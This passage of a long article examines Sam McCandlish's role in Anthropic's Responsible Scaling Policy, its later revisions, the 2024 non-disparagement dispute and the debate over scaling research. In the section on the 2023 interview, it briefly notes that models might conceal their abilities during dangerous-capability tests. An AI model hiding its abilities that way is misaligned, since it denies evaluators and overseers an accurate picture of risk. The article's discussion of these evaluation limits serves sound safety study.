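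Version 2.0 replaced the sixfold figure with informal forecasts. It also lengthened the test interval from three months to six, because the short deadline had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones. Anthropic itself had reached the verdict of "minimal risk". In the new version, the company promised to commission an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed the procedures.

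In the same announcement, Anthropic also named Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer and McCandlish's co-lead on the scaling laws, as the next Responsible Scaling Officer. McCandlish would focus on his work as chief technology officer. Anthropic did not link the change to the lapses. It said it was expanding its work on the policy, and it advertised for a Head of Responsible Scaling to coordinate the many teams involved. That suggests the job had become too big for an executive with another full-time role.

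Kaplan also took over a more powerful role. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the officer approves training and deployment decisions, reviews major contracts, makes sure the work has enough resources, and settles unclear points in the text. Version 1.0 did not explicitly give McCandlish any of these powers.

### Should the officer also run the technical work?

McCandlish was chief technology officer throughout his term, so he had to enforce a policy that could stop work he helped to run.

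Someone in that position is well suited to the job. The tests depend on effective compute, so the officer needs to know how far a training run has got and whether the measurements are reliable. A pause would also leave expensive chips idle, and engineers are more likely to accept that from an executive they already answer to. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025 and advised the officer, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that making models resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards) involved many departments with other priorities. The officer had to meet them regularly and take part in many of their decisions. An outsider with no power over those departments would probably have got less done.

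On the other hand, McCandlish was partly judging himself, since some of the shortcomings he had to report could have been in his own area. If a model had reached a test's threshold, he would have had a strong interest in finding that the test was too strict. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" at Anthropic to declare that models lacked the abilities in question. Karnofsky was writing about later and more demanding thresholds, and he believes that the company's decisions were reasonable. But he was an adviser with no training runs of his own to protect, and the pressure on a chief technology officer would be at least as strong.

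The board and the Trust were the main checks on the officer. Both were to receive his reports and the test results, and the board had to approve any change to the policy after consulting the Trust. But the Trust could not veto changes, and both bodies depended heavily on information from the officer. The anonymous line let staff report concerns without going through him. It could reveal a hidden breach, but it would be less useful against an honest misjudgement that nobody recognised.

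The handover did not settle this, since Kaplan too was a founder and senior research executive. A critic responding to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected that decisions now rested on "the personal judgment of Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan" instead of tests set in advance. That fairly describes version 2.0, under which staff write a report arguing that a model is far enough below the thresholds, the chief executive and the officer decide whether they agree, and the board and Trust learn of the decision before release. Anthropic explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. The change may well have led to better tests, but it removed a check that existed in McCandlish's time.

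### What became of the policy

In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define each safety level before training models at the level below. Two months later it switched on ASL-3 protections for the first time, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low.

The biggest change came with version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the original policy as a commitment to pause if Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic no longer promised to pause regardless of what its rivals did. It reasoned that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the world might end up less safe.

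The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals. It still commits to delaying development of models that could greatly speed up AI research in two situations. One is when it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The other is when all its rivals at that level have strong safety measures and Anthropic has not yet matched them.

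One check became stronger, because the board and the Trust must now both approve the Risk Report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends largely on the risks that other developers already pose.

Karnofsky led the rewrite and had pushed for it for about a year. His main argument is that if a company can neither show that a model is safe nor convince others that it is dangerous, pausing alone would make it look alarmist and encourage its competitors. More than nine months after the switch to ASL-3, he writes, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The old policy also seemed to require protection against state-backed hackers within perhaps two years, and he saw no plausible way to do that without halting development, possibly for years. He thinks ambitious but achievable goals get more done, and gives the work on jailbreaks as an example.

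The main objection is that Anthropic broke a promise. The first commenter under Karnofsky's post recalls employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and telling the commenter to hold Anthropic to its thresholds. The commenter also says they dismissed the commenter's warning that the security goals were out of reach. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but points out that the policy always allowed for revision, including if other developers did not make similar commitments.

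The critics have the stronger argument about the version that McCandlish oversaw. Version 1.0 let the board change the text, but its only exception for competition was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Under a footnote, Anthropic could not use the danger of other companies' language models as a reason to relax a model's safety level. The broader exception that Karnofsky describes fits version 2.0 much better, because a footnote there allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones. Version 3.0 was therefore a bigger break with the 2023 text than his account suggests, though this does not show that it is worse policy.

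Four smaller revisions followed, up to version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. They let the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at least 200 employees must receive the full Risk Reports, whereas under version 3.0 all staff with regular clearance were to receive them. Version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic may pause whenever it thinks fit, even if the policy doesn't require it.

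No known source records what part McCandlish played in these later decisions. Neither the published texts of version 3 nor Karnofsky's account of the rewrite names him.

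## What has he said in public about AI safety, and how was it answered?

McCandlish rarely speaks in public about AI safety. His known statements are a press interview in September 2023, two comments on an internet forum in mid-2024, and a remark in the founders' recorded conversation later that year. He gave the interview and wrote the comments while he was the officer in charge of the RSP. No statements from 2025 or 2026 are known.

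### The 2023 interview

When Anthropic published the policy, McCandlish acknowledged to VentureBeat, a technology news site, that there was "always some level of arbitrariness in drawing boundaries" between the AI Safety Levels. Anthropic meant the levels to reflect different tiers of risk only roughly, so a model just below a boundary could be nearly as dangerous as one just above it. He also expected the company to revise the policy as it learned.

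He was equally cautious about the tests. "We can never be totally sure we are catching everything," he said, and the article gives one reason, which is that models might conceal their abilities. In the conversation that Anthropic recorded in 2024, one of the founders pointed out that it is easy to show a model can do at least a certain amount, but hard to show it can do no more. A model may also fail a test simply because the testers overlooked a useful technique, and some tests during McCandlish's term did leave out standard techniques.

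McCandlish said that because Anthropic both releases models and tests them, "there is a temptation to make the tests too easy". He pointed to a safeguard, which was that the board had to approve every change to the policy, and accepted that this could slow the response to new dangers.

That safeguard stops staff from quietly rewriting a threshold, but it doesn't help if a test is too easy because the people running it don't push the model hard enough. In that case there is no change for the board to approve. The directors are also responsible for the same company, so they may feel some of the same temptation. If McCandlish was right about the temptation, his argument also counts against version 2.0 of the policy, under which staff could change individual tests without asking the board.

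### The non-disparagement agreements

A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise a company. If a confidentiality clause covers the agreement, the person who signed it can't say that it exists. In May 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had used such agreements and had put departing employees' vested equity (shares they had already earned) at risk if they refused to sign. Some weeks later Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant sum for a similar secret promise. He said he knew this from private information and was not aware of any threat to vested equity at Anthropic.

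Former employees are among the few people who could tell outsiders that a company is ignoring its safety policy. If some have secretly agreed not to criticise the company, nobody can know whether the others are silent because they have no complaints.

McCandlish replied on the forum. His post history, *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*, shows two comments, both from this exchange. He made these points in the first:

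- Anthropic had never tied non-disparagement agreements to vested equity.
- It had included standard non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States.
- It had come to see this as conflicting with its mission, and had been removing the terms since 1 June.
- Anyone who had signed was free to say so, and Anthropic regretted that "some previous agreements were unclear on this point".
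- It would not enforce the agreements against people who raised concerns about safety.

He also asked readers to "keep up the pressure on us and other AI developers". The account was new and unverified, so another user noted that Jack Clark, also a co-founder, had confirmed on Twitter that the comment was Anthropic's official position. The comment is therefore better evidence of the company's view than of McCandlish's own.

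The word "unclear" drew most of the criticism. Habryka said that, as far as he could tell, it was "a straightforward lie". He was very confident that the agreements explicitly banned any mention of the non-disparagement clause. Neel Nanda, a researcher who had left Anthropic, confirmed that his own agreement did, and said he couldn't see how anyone could misread it. He added that he wouldn't be very surprised if McCandlish hadn't known about it.

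In the second comment, McCandlish wrote that Anthropic was "not claiming" it had never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement. He said that anyone who had signed one was now free to say so, even if the agreement required secrecy, and that anyone with concerns could email human resources. Habryka replied that this did not answer his question. He wanted McCandlish to confirm on the record that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign such agreements.

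McCandlish did not reply again, leaving several questions unanswered. Nanda had asked whether Anthropic would still enforce the agreements against criticism unrelated to safety. Anthropic later released Nanda from his whole agreement, but he said its position on other people remained unclear. Others asked whether people who resigned had received the same offer as those the company dismissed, and why Anthropic had said nothing when the OpenAI story broke. One employee who left in June 2023 said the company had never offered him such an agreement.

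The best defence of Anthropic came from a commenter who had founded a startup and had received two severance templates, one from a leading investor and one from a law firm. Both contained a non-disparagement clause and a confidentiality clause. Companies include the confidentiality clause mainly so that the next person to leave can't learn the size of the payment and demand the same. An employee who refused to sign at Anthropic would probably have lost a few weeks' or months' extra pay, whereas people at OpenAI stood to lose shares they had already earned.

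This explanation of how the clauses got into the contracts is plausible, and it makes them look much less sinister. A forum user called kave agreed that it would matter, but said the case would be worse if Anthropic's leaders had kept the clause after someone asked them to remove it. One of the company's critics has since reported that Anthropic refused at least one such request, but did not name the employee who made it.

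The defence doesn't justify the word "unclear". Some agreements may have been unclear, but Nanda's was explicit, and a reader of the first comment would not have guessed that any were explicit. McCandlish came close to admitting this in his second comment. There is no evidence of what he knew when he wrote the first, so we can't tell whether he meant to mislead. He did announce a real change in practice, which freed people to speak.

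Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety commitments, responded to McCandlish's request for pressure by asking Anthropic to publish the agreement that sets out the powers of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. He also asked it to confirm whether the RSP had replaced an earlier policy of not meaningfully advancing the frontier with its model releases. McCandlish did not respond to either request on the forum.

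### "A solvable problem"

Most transcripts of the founders' 2024 conversation do not name the speakers. Stein-Perlman published excerpts that do, and attributes one remark about the RSP to McCandlish. He said the policy reflects a view many of the founders share, that safety is "a solvable problem" but a very hard one that will take an enormous amount of work. He said the car industry had built its safety institutions over many years, and he doubted that AI would allow that much time. He argued that Anthropic therefore had to work out quickly which institutions AI needs and "try to build them here first, but make it exportable".

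He gave no argument in this excerpt that the problem is solvable. The car comparison is also less reassuring than it sounds, because much of what makes cars safe comes from regulators, crash investigators and courts that the manufacturers don't control. An institution that starts inside one company has to become independent of it at some point, and he did not say how.

Other companies did copy the general idea. Dario Amodei said in the conversation that the three most prominent AI companies all had similar policies within a few months of Anthropic's. Stein-Perlman gave Anthropic only a little credit for this.

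Stein-Perlman mainly criticized the importance that the founders gave the policy. Tom Brown had compared its standing at Anthropic to that of the US Constitution and called it a "holy document". Amodei said it blocked any part of the company that was out of line with its safety values, and Chris Olah said it gave every team a reason to care about safety. Stein-Perlman replied to both that he would agree if the RSP were stronger. He thought it was "not very ambitious" and quite insufficient to prevent a catastrophe from Anthropic's models. Anthropic had still not defined ASL-4, and he worried that the ASL-3 safeguards would be too weak for the most capable ASL-3 models. He also doubted that the policy mattered to most employees as much as the founders suggested.

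Stein-Perlman was right that a policy can't block much if its upper levels are blank. Jared Kaplan was more guarded than the other founders and said setting the tests and thresholds had been much harder than he expected. Nobody outside the company could check the claims about its culture. A commenter suggested surveying employees at AI companies on whether they knew what would trigger a pause and whether the policy had ever affected their work.

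### Did the research on scaling serve safety?

The founders also defended the scaling research McCandlish is known for in the conversation. The transcript of Anthropic's recording doesn't show which of them made the argument, so it can't be attributed to him. They said the research belonged to the safety team that Amodei had started at OpenAI, and that it served safety in two ways.

One reason for scaling models up was forecasting. If researchers could show where AI was heading, people would be more likely to take them, and the risks, seriously. The other reason was that safety techniques needed better models to work on. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. This teaches the model little if it can't produce a sensible answer. One founder said that the models of the time weren't smart enough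 for RLHF, and that this was "the whole reason for scaling these models up".

The founders had this reason before Anthropic existed. In 2019, Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted a language model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. RLHF also became a standard part of making AI assistants.

Critics answer that the work sped up a dangerous race despite the good motives behind it. By Hao's account, Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale its language model as fast as possible but hold back its release. He wanted to train GPT-3 on 10,000 of the most powerful chips available, at a time when a few dozen counted as a lot. Some colleagues preferred to go more gradually. After GPT-3 came out in 2020, DeepMind put more resources into large language models. Researchers at Google and Meta asked their leaders to do the same, but those leaders mostly held off until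 ChatGPT appeared. The critics also point out that RLHF made language models much easier to sell.

The scaling laws also directly affected the founders. One person who left OpenAI with Amodei told Hao that the laws meant the cost of training a leading model would keep going up, so anyone who wanted to start a competitor was "on a clock".

One reply is that a slower start could have been more dangerous. Chips would have kept improving while nobody used them for very large models. When a company did, its models could have advanced many steps at once, leaving society little time to react. Paul Christiano, who helped to invent RLHF, believes in hindsight that this effect was real. He guesses that avoiding such a jump did more good than all the extra safety research that slower progress would have allowed. But the argument assumes chip supply would have grown nearly as fast without demand from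 AI companies, and that demand led manufacturers to build more chips.

The case for forecasting has recently become stronger. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published how the loss of the company's models had fallen over time and proposed using loss in safety standards shared by all developers. Kaplan replied with Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called loss an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. For example, it doesn't measure what later reinforcement learning adds.

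The plan is for developers to agree on a level of loss that none of them will go below until they can understand and monitor their models better. Pachocki expects major new abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026), though he writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". Davidmanheim, the post's author, objects that the companies' figures aren't comparable because Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If one company counts 120 tokens and the other 160, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.75, so the second model looks far better.

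Dates are hard to forecast too. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. A forecaster who extended the old trend would have badly underestimated the recent drop. Scaling laws predict loss from compute, data and model size, so this finding doesn't refute them. To predict when models will reach a given loss, a forecaster must also guess how fast companies will add compute and improve their methods.

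The evidence supports the founders' account of their motives and the critics' account of the effects. The forecasts were useful mostly to the companies making them. Kaplan himself notes that labs rarely share this kind of data, and the two published curves came out more than six years after the scaling-laws paper. The effect on competition was quicker and is better documented, but it is much less clear how much of it came from the paper, since the reactions Hao describes were to GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Nobody can show how soon another company would have done the same, or whether a later and more sudden jump would have been worse.

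Anthropic's remaining defence is that a leading AI company can influence others to adopt safer habits. McCandlish's first forum comment said that Anthropic existed partly to "spur a race to the top on AI safety". Amodei made the same case in October 2026, in a reply to the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He argued that a company can do this far better from the frontier, and listed costly steps that Anthropic had taken, such as supporting a California safety law and putting strict biological safeguards on its models. Calvin had pointed to deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, which Amodei considered ordinary business. Both lists are accurate, but neither shows whether other companies became safer because of Anthropic.

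In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. StanislavKrym quotes the announcement in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). McCandlish was responsible for pretraining when he became chief architect, but he has made no known public comment on the delay.
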